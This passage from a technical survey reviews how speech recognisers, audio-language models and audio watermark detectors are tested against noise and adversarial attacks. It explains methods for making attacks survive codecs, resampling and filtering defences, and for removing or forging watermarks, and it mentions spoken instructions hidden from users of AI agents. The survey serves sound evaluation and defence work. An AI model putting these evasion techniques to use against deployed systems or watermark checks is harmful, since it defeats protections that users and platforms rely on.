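The decibel figures here give the level of background noise, not the SNR. The attack succeeds less often as the noise rises, but its success rate stays above 75% even in the moving car. These results are only roughly comparable with the file results, because the over-the-air prefixes used more phrases and had to resemble a notification tone or a car horn. Listeners rated the prefixes 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for ordinary sounds.

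Indoors, the loudspeaker stood only 20 cm from the laptop for insertion and 10 cm for replacement. Direct sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so it would be 24 dB weaker at 1.6 m than at 10 cm. These results establish a risk from a device on the same desk. A tester would have to repeat the experiment with the loudspeaker across the room to assess the risk from there.

The "synchronisation-free" attack does not require anyone to align the samples, but the prefix still has to arrive at roughly the right time. In tests with five people speaking freely, the attacker played it as someone began to speak or during a pause. In the simulated channels, noise and reverberation stop before the speech starts, whereas in a real room they continue. Liu, Innuganti and Yan report that steady white noise, which their simulation included, hardly affected the attack, while clicks and claps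 noticeably weakened it. This is typical of EOT, which protects an attack best against the kinds of channel the attacker simulated.

### Codecs that remove attacks, and attacks that survive codecs

Some developers compress incoming audio to try to remove adversarial perturbations. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this on 1,000 recordings in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They calculated a PGD attack on each recogniser alone, then passed the attacked audio through a codec. The attack changed each audio sample by at most 0.001, in recordings whose loudest sample was 1.

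| Codec | WER, Whisper base | WER, Wav2Vec2 base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 4.5 kbps | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC, 4.5 kbps | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi, 4.4 kbps | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Clean speech without a codec gave WERs of 5.3% and 3.9%, so the three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) removed most of the attack's damage. MP3 and Opus lowered Whisper's WER but raised Wav2Vec2's, presumably because the heavy compression harmed the speech more than the attack had.

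This attack did not account for the codec. When Prescott and colleagues first included the codec in an attack, they used the usual shortcut for rounding, which leaves the codec out of the gradient calculation. Even with five times the budget, the new attack raised Whisper's WER to only about 7% with each neural codec. The earlier, smaller attack did more damage, a strong sign that the new attack's search had failed.

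The problem lies in how these codecs store sound. They replace a vector $r$, which describes a short piece of audio, with the nearest entry $e_j$ in a fixed list, and then use further lists to encode what remains. As with rounding, the true gradient is almost always zero, and the shortcut ignores the lists altogether. Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them while calculating the attack:

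$$w_j=\frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(-\|r-e_k\|_2^2/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature. For two entries at squared distances of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 when $\tau=1$, so a change in $r$ has a gradual effect. At $\tau=0.1$ nearly all the weight goes to the nearer entry, as in the real codec. The attack lowered $\tau$ as it ran, and the final test used the unmodified codec.

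The new attack generally did much more damage than the one that ignored the codec. A moderate number of lists had often seemed best against the earlier attack, since too few lost speech and too many preserved the perturbation, but that advantage largely disappeared against the new one. A developer who had chosen the setting from the first test would have tuned the codec to a weak attacker. *When Evil Calls* reports a similar result for resampling. Reducing the audio to 16 kHz and then restoring its original sampling rate stopped all ten attacks, but nine of them worked again once the team had recalculated them for that step.

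Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, show that an attacker can also make a model produce a chosen output after the audio has gone through ordinary compression. Their attack concentrates on parts of the sound that codecs preserve and accounts for a range of bitrates. With Opus at moderate bitrates, it succeeded in 85.5% of cases on average across three audio-language models. On one model, a waveform attack prepared for compression in the same way, with about the same SNR, never succeeded in more than 26% of cases.

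They attribute the difference to the form of the perturbation, not to how they optimised it. The comparison supports the claim that form matters, but another of their tests shows that optimisation matters too. Without training over several bitrates, attack success on music fell to zero at 32 kbps and below.

AAC, another common codec, almost completely stopped the attack for speech on two of the three models, and attacks made for one model did not work on the others. Nobody played the recordings through a loudspeaker. In the waveform comparison, the SNR was only 5.8 dB, so the perturbation had about a quarter of the original recording's power.

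The two codec studies are compatible because they tested different attacks. The perturbations that neural codecs removed so well were far fainter (probably around 40 dB for typical speech) than those of Roh and colleagues, whose attacker, unlike the other study's, had prepared for the codec. A test that adds compression only after the attack is finished measures protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. If the codec is a normal part of the system, the tester should include it in the attack and check the result at several bitrates and with at least one codec that the attack did not use.

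### When a file is enough

A digital test is enough when attackers submit audio as files, as they usually do with deepfake and watermark detectors. The test should still include the platform's resampling and compression. For a telephone or conferencing service, the tester should send the audio through real calls, but needs a loudspeaker only if the attack has to pass through a room.

A developer looking for weaknesses in a system that listens through a microphone can start with files, because direct access to the samples gives the attacker more control. An attack that fails as a file is unlikely to work when the same recording is played aloud, except for ultrasonic commands, where the microphone itself creates the audible signal. Anyone who claims that an attack works in a room needs to test it with physical playback. Simulated channels are useful for choosing which attacks to play, but Protopopov's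 results show why they can't replace physical playback.

The published studies differ widely in how well another tester could repeat them.

| Detail | Protopopov | Liu, Innuganti and Yan, indoors | Liu, Yu and colleagues, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Not reported | 10 or 20 cm | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m |
| Room | Not reported | Two, with floor dimensions | Two, with dimensions |
| Devices | Named | Named | Named |
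| Playback level | Not reported | Not reported | 60 to 70 dB |
| Background level | Not reported | 42 and 60 dB | 50 dB |
| Repetitions | 10 per attack | 10 per pair of prefix and speech | 10 recordings, up to 3 attempts each |

A tester should record all of these, measure both sound levels at the microphone, and note any noise suppression or automatic gain control on the receiving device. The room's RT60 is more informative than its dimensions alone. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which covers spoken instructions hidden from the users of AI agents, also varies the angle at which the sound arrives and how much it overlaps with other speech, and a tester should record both. Each session should include clean speech and random noise at the attack's level, played through the same equipment.

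Playing one attack 100 times shows how reliable it is in that room, but not whether another sentence would work. Liu, Innuganti and Yan made 100 indoor recordings per recogniser and room for insertion, but used only five prefixes and two speech samples, so the recordings are not 100 independent trials. It is usually better to play 20 different attacks five times each than one attack 100 times, and to report the results for each attack. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

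## Comparing corruption results with attack results

Three benchmarks, one for speech recognisers and two for watermarks, include both corruption and attack tests of the same systems. Their results give little support for the idea that systems that do well in noise also do well under attack. A reliable link would let testers skip most attack testing, which needs gradients or thousands of queries for each recording, and rely on corruption tests, which need only a few noise files and no access to the model.

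### How Speech Robust Bench scores a recogniser

Shah and colleagues presented Speech Robust Bench at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Most of its 114 scenarios start from clean speech: 5.4 hours of English audiobooks from LibriSpeech, 3.8 hours of TED talks from TEDLIUM, and ten hours of Spanish audiobooks. The team added noise, echo, room responses, filters and special effects to these recordings, usually at four severities. The benchmark also includes synthetic speech, accented speech, and dinner parties and meetings recorded with near and distant microphones.

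The benchmark's two attacks, utterance-specific PGD and a universal perturbation, are both white-box. Each published attack score is an average over SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. Testers can download most of the corrupted recordings, but they have to compute the attacks separately for each recogniser.

To average over unlike corruptions, Shah and colleagues divide the WER degradation by an estimate of how badly the corruption damaged the sound. Their published figures fit the formula

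$$\text{weighted degradation}=100\times\frac{\text{WER degradation}}{q}$$

where $q$ is the loss of quality according to PESQ and DNSMOS, on a scale where 50 is average. Errors on recordings that sound fine therefore count for more. For Whisper large-v2 at dinner parties recorded from across the room, the WER degradation is 48.6 points and $q$ is 102.2, which gives a weighted score of 47.6.

The weighting can distort an average. Because the accented Spanish recordings were clean, with a $q$ of 29.3, Canary's 205-point degradation on them becomes a weighted score of 700. This condition alone puts Canary last of six recognisers on Spanish, and without it Canary would be second. A low $q$ means a clean recording, but $q$ doesn't measure how hard the accent is.

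Shah and colleagues report attack scores as WER degradation in points, without weighting them, because an attack produces a different sound for each recogniser. Suppose an attack adds 50 points to the WER of two recognisers, with a $q$ of 40 for one and 80 for the other. The weighted scores would be 125 and 62.5, so the second recogniser would look twice as robust. That might be partly justified if the attack had to damage the sound more to succeed. But PGD with an SNR limit isn't designed to keep $q$ low, so the difference could be accidental.

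### Nine recognisers, ranked by corruption and by attack

The table gives the results for nine English recognisers, with ranks in brackets. Rank 1 is the most robust.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Corruption, weighted | Utterance-specific attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 (1) | 53.6 (4) | 6.2 (3) |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 15.0 (2) | 69.1 (7) | 10.9 (6) |
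| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 15.4 (3) | 56.6 (5) | 3.7 (2) |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | 15.9 (4) | 71.2 (8) | 8.4 (5) |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 (5) | 61.7 (6) | 14.8 (8) |
| Wav2Vec2 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 33.5 (6.5) | 41.0 (3) | 7.0 (4) |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 (6.5) | 36.8 (2) | 13.9 (7) |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 (8) | 88.5 (9) | 2.7 (1) |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 9.7% | 42.4 (9) | 31.1 (1) | 16.6 (9) |

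Whisper large-v2 has the best corruption score but only the fourth-best score under the utterance-specific attack. Wav2Vec2 large is last on corruption and first under that attack. A *rank correlation* measures how well two orders agree over the whole list:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recognisers and $d$ is the difference between a recogniser's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For corruption and the utterance-specific attack, the squared differences add up to 152.5, which gives −0.27, or −0.28 with the usual correction for the tie. Taken at face value, this means the recognisers that cope better with corruption are slightly more vulnerable to attack.

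This correlation is weak evidence, because nine recognisers would give one at least this far from zero almost half the time even if the two orders were unrelated. Only a value beyond about ±0.7 would be surprising. Removing a single model can also change the result a lot. The correlation is −0.63 without Whisper base and +0.04 without Wav2Vec2 large. The nine recognisers are not independent either, because three are versions of Whisper, two of Parakeet and two of Wav2Vec2.

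Ranking removes the difference in units between the two scores, but they still measure different things. The corruption score includes accents, dinner party recordings and synthetic speech, which are not perturbations of a clean recording. The correlation is −0.19 when the corruption score includes only the five categories in which the team altered clean speech. Canary's utterance-specific attack score also comes from LibriSpeech alone, while the scores for the Whisper, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT models average LibriSpeech and TEDLIUM.

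Shah and colleagues also list results for each dataset, apparently without the weighting, although the column heading suggests otherwise. These include both scores for 15 recognisers on each of the two English datasets. The correlation between corruption and the utterance-specific attack is +0.53 on LibriSpeech and +0.15 on TEDLIUM. Because the correlation changes sign with the choice of models and recordings, it does not justify skipping a test.

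Corruption results may be more useful for comparing versions of one model. On LibriSpeech, the large, medium, small and base versions of Whisper rank in the same order on the corruption and attack tests, and the 2022 Whisper study found the same order for white noise and PGD. But of four Wav2Vec2 models on LibriSpeech, the two most robust to corruption were the two least robust to attack.

### When the attack may be too weak

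The contrast between Whisper large-v2 and Wav2Vec2 large comes entirely from the TED talks. The table gives the WER degradation in points, averaged over the SNR levels.

| Recogniser | Audiobooks, white noise | Audiobooks, attack | TED talks, white noise | TED talks, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.5 | 43.6 | 2.6 | 63.6 |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 28.2 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| Wav2Vec2 base | 36.4 | 53.6 | 30.0 | 19.9 |

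On audiobooks, the attack did almost the same damage to Whisper large-v2 and Wav2Vec2 large. On TED talks, it did less damage to both Wav2Vec2 models than white noise did. According to the appendix, the noise was 10 dB louder than the attack at each severity level, but a good white-box attack should easily make up for that difference. In the 2022 Whisper study, PGD did as much damage as white noise that was 40 dB louder.

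The search may therefore have stalled on these recordings, in which case Wav2Vec2 ranked first more because the attack was weak than because the model is robust. The noise levels are also uncertain, because the main text gives 10 to 40 dB for environmental noise and the appendix gives 0 to 30 dB. If the white noise was also at 10 to 40 dB, PGD did less damage than random noise of the same power, and the search almost certainly failed. Running the search for more steps and aiming it at random target phrases would help show whether it failed.

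Shah and colleagues propose architecture as an explanation. They found that attacks degraded WER least in *CTC* models, which, like DeepSpeech, give each frame its own letter probabilities. Parakeet CTC is one too, but it ranked eighth of nine under the utterance-specific attack, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

### Why Whisper base is both worst and best

Whisper base is the worst of the nine models under the utterance-specific attack, at 88.5 points, and the best under the universal attack, at 2.7. The rank correlation between the two attacks across the nine models is −0.48, lower than either attack's correlation with the corruption test. Describing a model as "robust to white-box attack" therefore means little unless the attack is specified.

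Shah and colleagues interpret the low universal score as a sign that perturbations carry over less well between recordings on small versions of Whisper. They may be right, but the universal perturbation also did less damage to Whisper base than white noise did (3.6 points versus 11.0 on audiobooks, and 1.7 versus 8.8 on TED talks). The 2022 Whisper study did far more damage to the medium version with a universal perturbation aimed at its language classifier, though it used multilingual speech.

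The printed algorithm for the universal attack contains a mistake that makes the result harder to judge. It adjusts the perturbation only when the attack already works on a recording, so a perturbation that starts at zero would never change. The attack did do damage, so the code must differ from the printed version, but a reader can't tell from the paper when the search stopped.

The benchmark also averages the two attack scores, but the average for Whisper base, 45.6, does not describe either attack. A tester should use the score that matches the threat model. This is the utterance-specific score if the attacker can process each recording before uploading it, or the universal score if the attacker has to add the same sound to whatever someone says.

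### AudioMarkBench and what came after it

AudioMarkBench, the 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tested the watermarking methods AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark. Its figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have found some of the same weaknesses.

Filters, echo and time stretching rarely removed a watermark when audio quality stayed at a ViSQOL score of 3 or more. Liu and colleagues explain that the developers had trained the methods on such distortions. The neural codecs EnCodec and SoundStream and the ordinary codec Opus, which were not part of that training, removed most of the watermarks at the same level of quality. Results from one corruption test are therefore a poor predictor even of other corruption results. For example, AudioSeal missed 9% of the marked recordings after white noise at 20 dB followed by MP3, but 99% after EnCodec followed by MP3.

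Under white-box removal at a nominal 20 dB, every method had a false negative rate of 1. Liu and colleagues also ran a second white-box attack, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, with these results:

| SNR | Removed: AudioSeal | Removed: Timbre | Removed: WavMark | Forged: AudioSeal | Forged: Timbre | Forged: WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
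| 40 dB | 25% | 85% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 dB | 0% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The corruption tests partly predicted how well watermarks resist removal, as AudioSeal was the most robust method on both kinds of test. They did not predict resistance to forgery. Ordinary processing, except for coarse quantisation, almost never made a detector report a watermark that wasn't there, and black-box attacks did so only by badly damaging the sound. But a white-box perturbation with a millionth of the recording's power forged an AudioSeal or WavMark watermark every time.

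Black-box results can mislead in the same way. In a small test on music, Square Attack removed no AudioSeal watermarks, even at an SNR of 12.8 dB, but a white-box attack removed all of them at 20 dB. A tester with only query access would have thought the watermarks were very hard to remove.

Corruption and attack results were more consistent about which speakers were more affected. Liu and colleagues found that Gaussian noise, Square Attack and the white-box attack all removed watermarks more often from recordings labelled female than from those labelled male, though HopSkipJump showed no such difference. In Speech Robust Bench, attacks also raised Whisper's WER more for women than for men on LibriSpeech. A gap between groups in a noise test is therefore a good reason to break down attack results by group too.

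Later work covers more methods. *SoK* (2025) ran 22 removal attacks, each with more than five settings, on nine watermarking schemes. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports that no watermark it tested withstood every class of transformation, and that detection under neural codecs generally fell at lower bitrates, even when the audio still sounded good. *NeuMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for use with neural codecs, reports that AudioSeal remains highly competitive under ordinary signal processing but degrades severely when a neural codec regenerates the speech.

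Results for the same watermark can differ widely between studies, even in plain white noise. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) detected AudioSeal in only 52% of marked recordings with white noise at 20 dB. In *CRAW* (2026), AudioSeal had an F1 score of 0.992 in white noise, where 1 means no missed watermarks and no false alarms. The noise level, the recordings or the detection threshold could each explain the gap, so a report should state all three.

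Reporting only one kind of error can also hide a problem. In the same white noise, DeltaMark, the watermark proposed in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, was still detectable in 99.7% of marked recordings, but its false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 15.1%.

### Who was the target in VoxWatermark?

VoxWatermark, the 2026 benchmark by Sedaghati and colleagues, tests two detectors designed to recognise any watermark, including those from unfamiliar schemes. WMD processes each recording once. AudioWMD, the team's own detector, scores the recording and seven altered copies, then uses the variation in scores to decide whether the recording is watermarked. The first test set contains languages absent from the training data, and the second contains English in various accents. Both use watermarking schemes that were also absent from the training data.

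| Test | WMD, set 1 | AudioWMD, set 1 | WMD, set 2 | AudioWMD, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed, AUROC | 57.1% | 63.8% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| No-box average, AUROC | 51.3% | 54.3% | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| White-box, AUROC | 48.6% | 77.2% | 41.2% | 70.0% |
| HopSkipJump on waveform, marks detected | 85.2% | 69.5% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| HopSkipJump on spectrogram, marks detected | 96.1% | 3.9% | 100% | 2.5% |
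| Square Attack, marks detected | 40.6% | 77.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% |

Which detector performs better depends on the attack. AudioWMD performs much better in the white-box rows, but it catches almost no recordings from the spectrogram version of HopSkipJump, while WMD catches nearly all of them. The no-box averages differ by three points at most, so a reader could not infer these large gaps from them.

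AudioWMD's white-box result is suspicious because it is better than the result on unperturbed recordings. An attacker with AudioWMD's gradients should never do worse than leaving the recordings alone. The probable explanation is that the attack targeted the watermark's own decoder. According to its description, it uses that decoder's gradients to try to change the hidden bits that the decoder reads. WMD and AudioWMD don't read bits, so the attack can't have been aimed at them and is a transfer attack for both detectors in the table, even though it is white-box for the watermark.

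The black-box attacks also seem to have had a different target, probably the watermark's own detector. HopSkipJump only keeps recordings that fool its target, so if Sedaghati and colleagues had run it against WMD, WMD should have missed every finished recording. Instead, WMD caught at least 85% of them, and AudioWMD caught at least 69% of those from the waveform version.

The attacks targeted a different system, which explains why the scores didn't collapse but not why some rose. In the first set, AudioWMD detected 9% of unperturbed marked recordings and 77% after Square Attack. It may be detecting traces of the attack's processing instead of the watermark, or the attacked recordings may contain watermarks that are easier to detect. A tester could check for the first by applying the same processing to unmarked recordings and counting the false alarms. The benchmark does not show that AudioWMD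 resists white-box attack, because that would require attacking AudioWMD directly.

### How many recordings are enough

Attack tests usually cover far fewer recordings than corruption tests because attacking each recording takes so much computing. AudioMarkBench used 20,000 recordings per dataset and method for its no-box tests and 200 for most of its attacks. A result of zero is much less informative in the smaller test. The limit of about $3/n$ after $n$ failed random trials also applies to $n$ independent recordings, so an attack with no successes on 200 recordings could have a true success rate as high as about 1.5%. The table gives this limit at 95% confidence, found by solving $(1-r)^n=0.05$ for the success rate $r$. It also gives the approximate margin of error when the attack succeeds on half of the recordings.

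| Recordings | Highest plausible rate after no successes | Margin around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | ±22 points |
| 200 | 1.5% | ±7 points |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | ±2 points |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | ±0.7 points |

To support a claim that an attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of recordings, a tester needs about 300 failed attacks and no successes. At two minutes per recording, the time PGD took on Whisper medium in 2022, this takes ten hours of computing. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 100 hours.

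Published percentages sometimes imply a smaller sample than the text suggests. In AudioMarkBench's second white-box test, all 40 rates are multiples of 5%, so the test may have used only 20 recordings. If so, AudioSeal's measured removal rate of 0% at 60 dB would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. VoxWatermark describes 200 recordings for each watermarking method, but its black-box percentages fit 128 recordings per attack in the first set and 80 to 82 in the second.

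With so few recordings, some differences may be due to chance. In VoxWatermark's second set, WMD detected 69 of 82 recordings after Square Attack and AudioWMD detected 60 of 82. The 95% intervals, about 75 to 91% and 63 to 82%, overlap, so it is unclear which detector is better. Because both detectors were tested on the same recordings, a fairer comparison would count the recordings on which only one was right. The 92-point difference for HopSkipJump on spectrograms in the first set is far too large to be due to chance.

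WER needs a different interval calculation, because it isn't a share of recordings and a few bad transcripts can dominate it. A tester can randomly draw a new set of the same size from the test recordings, allowing repeats, and recompute the WER. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate interval. If each speaker contributed many recordings, it is safer to draw speakers at random and include all of their recordings. TEDLIUM's test set has 1,155 recordings but only 16 speakers, so results on it are a weaker guide to performance on new voices than its size suggests.

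None of these intervals allows for a weak attack, which could fail on all 20,000 recordings where a better one would succeed.

### A specimen results table

The figures below are invented for a hypothetical watermark detector. The tester set the detector's threshold in advance to give a false positive rate of 1% on clean speech.

| Group | Test | Severity or budget | Queries per recording | Median ViSQOL | Recordings | Marks missed | 95% interval |
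|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unperturbed | None | None | 5.0 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.3–0.9% |
| Corruption | Street noise | SNR 10 dB | None | 3.2 | 2,000 | 4.0% | 3.2–5.0% |
| Corruption | Neural codec | 6 kbps | None | 3.9 | 2,000 | 62.0% | 59.9–64.1% |
| Corruption | White noise | SNR 20 dB | None | 3.8 | 200 | 0% | At most 1.5% |
| Black-box | Square Attack on spectrogram | SNR at least 20 dB | 10,000 | 4.0 | 200 | 9.0% | 5.8–13.8% |
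| Black-box | Transfer from an open detector | SNR at least 30 dB | 1 | 4.5 | 200 | 31.0% | 25.0–37.7% |
| White-box | PGD, 5 starts of 1,000 steps | SNR at least 30 dB | Unlimited | 4.4 | 200 | 97.0% | 93.6–98.6% |

The table has no overall average because it would depend on how many tests of each kind the tester ran. White noise at 20 dB is the control for Square Attack, so both use the same 200 recordings. The transfer attack uses one query because the tester sends only the finished recording to the detector, but the report should also give the number of PGD steps run on the substitute.

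Forgery needs a second table with false positive rates for unmarked recordings. For a speech recogniser, the last two columns would give WER degradation and its interval, and a targeted attack would also need the share of transcripts that exactly match the target phrase. The 200 recordings for the attacks should come at random from the 2,000, so that the tester can count how many survived every corruption but failed under PGD.

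## Testing a defence against both

A developer who finds a weakness can retrain the system, process the audio before the system receives it, or add a detector that rejects suspicious recordings. Any of these can change how well the system works under both noise and attack, so the tester has to repeat both kinds of test.

### Training on noise

*Noise-augmented training* adds noise, reverberation or other corruptions to the training recordings and keeps the original transcripts. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether this training also protects against attack. They trained four recognisers on 100 hours of audiobooks in three ways: on unaltered speech, on speech played up to 5% faster or slower, and on speech with speed changes, background noise and reverberation. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's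 targeted attack for up to 3,000 steps, making 300 attacked recordings for each trained model.

Each cell in the table gives the result without augmentation, then with all three kinds.

| Recogniser | WER, clean | WER, noisy | Exact target | Segmental SNR of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 3.1%, 3.0% | 5.4%, 5.1% | 100%, 100% | 18.5, 18.3 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 8.2%, 8.6% | 19.5%, 11.5% | 88.3%, 74.0% | 9.3, 6.7 dB |
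| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 9.2%, 10.0% | 21.1%, 14.4% | 98.3%, 96.0% | 19.4, 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 9.9%, 8.5% | 19.9%, 18.9% | 100%, 100% | 28.9, 27.6 dB |

With noise augmentation, the two sequence-to-sequence models, which rely least on pre-trained parts, did clearly better on noisy speech. Attacks on them also had to be about 3 dB louder, but still succeeded at least 74% of the time. The other two models improved little on either test. Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness. That conclusion is too broad, because the result depends mainly on two of the four models. Their advice to use noise augmentation routinely is still reasonable, because it never made a model much easier to attack.

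A gain of 3 dB is about what we would expect from the theorem on Gaussian noise, because cutting the error rate in white noise from 10% to 1% moves the limit on the distance to the nearest error by only 5 dB.

Speed changes alone forced attacks on the Wav2Vec2 model to be 4.5 dB louder, but adding noise and reverberation to the speed changes removed nearly all of that gain, which suggests that chance in training also played a part. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary. The test noise also seems to come from the same collection as the training noise, which would inflate the results on noisy speech.

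### Training on attacks

*Adversarial training* puts attacks into the training data. At each step, the program runs a short PGD attack on the current model and then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the correct transcript more likely:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner attack makes training slow. In *TransferBreaker*, one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took Whisper medium 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial training and 5.20 hours with the study's method. Recognition takes no longer than before. Clean WER, averaged over all languages and recognisers, rose from 16.4% to 20.3% with standard adversarial training and to 18.9% with the study's method.

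*TransferBreaker* also tests whether this training helps with ordinary corruption, using babble at 15 dB and the AMR phone codec at 6.7 kbps on Polish speech. Each cell gives the WER after ordinary fine-tuning, then after the study's method.

| Recogniser | Clean | Babble | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6%, 12.0% | 12.9%, 13.2% | 17.8%, 15.6% |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 12.2%, 16.8% | 22.6%, 20.7% | 29.1%, 25.1% |
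| MMS-1B | 8.9%, 10.7% | 15.6%, 14.1% | 20.1%, 17.2% |

Babble raised the WER of the defended models by 1.2 to 3.9 points and that of the undefended models by 3.3 to 10.4 points. But these increases are measured from each model's clean WER, so a defence that raises clean WER looks better than it is. The defended Whisper model's WER rises less than the undefended one's, yet it still makes slightly more errors in babble.

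With the defence, Wav2Vec2 performs 4.6 points worse on clean speech and 1.9 points better in babble. Without attacks, the defence therefore improves average performance only if more than 71% of recordings contain babble at this level. For MMS-1B, the threshold is 55%. Noise-augmented training might give the same benefit with fewer drawbacks, but the study does not include that comparison.

The best training method against attacks depends on what the attacker knows. The table gives WERs for Whisper medium on Polish, with attacks at an SNR of at least 27 dB. The defended substitute is the attacker's own copy of the base model, trained with the same defence.

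| Training | Clean | Attack from base model | Attack from defended substitute | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Only on attacks from the base model | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | Not given | 57.0% |
| *TransferBreaker* | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

Training only on attacks from the base model gives the best result against those attacks but the worst against a white-box attacker. A developer who tested only with the attack used in training would think this method was the best of the four.

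Ordinary noise removal did much less. A standard speech denoiser, CleanUNet, left the WER under attack from the base model at 64.2%. A *diffusion purifier*, which typically adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a generative model, reduced the WER under attack to 51.8% but raised clean WER to 23.1%. Both WERs under attack are probably optimistic because the attack did not account for either program.

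### Removing what people cannot hear

A recogniser can respond to sounds that people can't hear, so an attacker can hide a perturbation in them. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, removed those sounds from the input of Kaldi, an open speech recogniser. They wanted to make successful attacks audible, and did not expect to stop every attack.

Their filter estimates a hearing threshold $H(n,k)$ for each frame $n$ and frequency band $k$, allowing for masking by louder sounds nearby. It then multiplies the signal's strength $S(n,k)$ by

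$$M(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+m\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the margin $m$ at 0 dB, the filter deletes only sound that the model of hearing classifies as inaudible. With a larger margin, it also deletes some audible sound. The team also discarded frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, and retrained the recogniser on filtered speech.

They first tried an existing attack that hides its perturbation below the hearing threshold. It never succeeded, because the filter removed the perturbation. They then built an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. They passed the gradients through the filter so that the search changed only the parts of the sound that would reach the recogniser. The attacker tried to make 50 recordings produce the same target sentence, with no limit on loudness.

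| System | Clean WER | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, with a hidden perturbation | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter, $m=0$ dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter, $m=6$ dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter, $m=12$ dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter, $m=14$ dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | None |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that the defence forced attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row, so it compares 37 successful attacks with only two. At a margin of 0 dB, where every attack succeeded, the increase was about 5 dB.

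The result of 0 out of 50 almost certainly reflects a weak search. Eisenhofer and colleagues themselves point out that, with no limit on loudness, the attacker could replace the recording with someone saying the target sentence. A recogniser with a WER of 7.83% would often transcribe that correctly. One possible cause is that the gradient is zero for every component the filter deletes, so the search gets no indication that making a component louder would get it through the filter.

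There is better evidence that the attacks became audible. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could easily tell the attacks on the filtered systems from clean recordings, even though the team had chosen the least noisy examples for the 12 dB margin. Audibility protects a voice assistant only if someone is in the room and recognises the noise as suspicious. It does little to protect a service that transcribes uploaded files without anyone listening.

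The evaluation does not include speech in background noise. Noise raises the hearing threshold, so the filter will delete more of the speech, and with a 12 dB margin it will delete some that listeners could have heard. A tester should run the noise ladder at the margin the developer intends to use.

### Why noise on old attacks proves little

A common way to test a defence is to take adversarial recordings made earlier, add random noise and count how many still work. As with codecs, this measures protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

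Since noise undoes the quietest possible attack about half the time, a tester could report that the defence halves the attack success rate.

An attacker who expects the noise can make the perturbation slightly louder. In the earlier example of a linear detector, white noise at an SNR of 20 dB moves the recording along the attack's direction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Lengthening the perturbation from 0.1 to 0.123 puts the recording 2.33 standard deviations past the boundary, so the attack works 99% of the time. The attacker overcomes the defence by making the perturbation less than 2 dB louder, which lowers the attack's SNR from 52 to about 50 dB.

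To attack a neural network, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws of noise, as in expectation over transformations. A test that omits this step isn't adaptive, even if it uses many old recordings.

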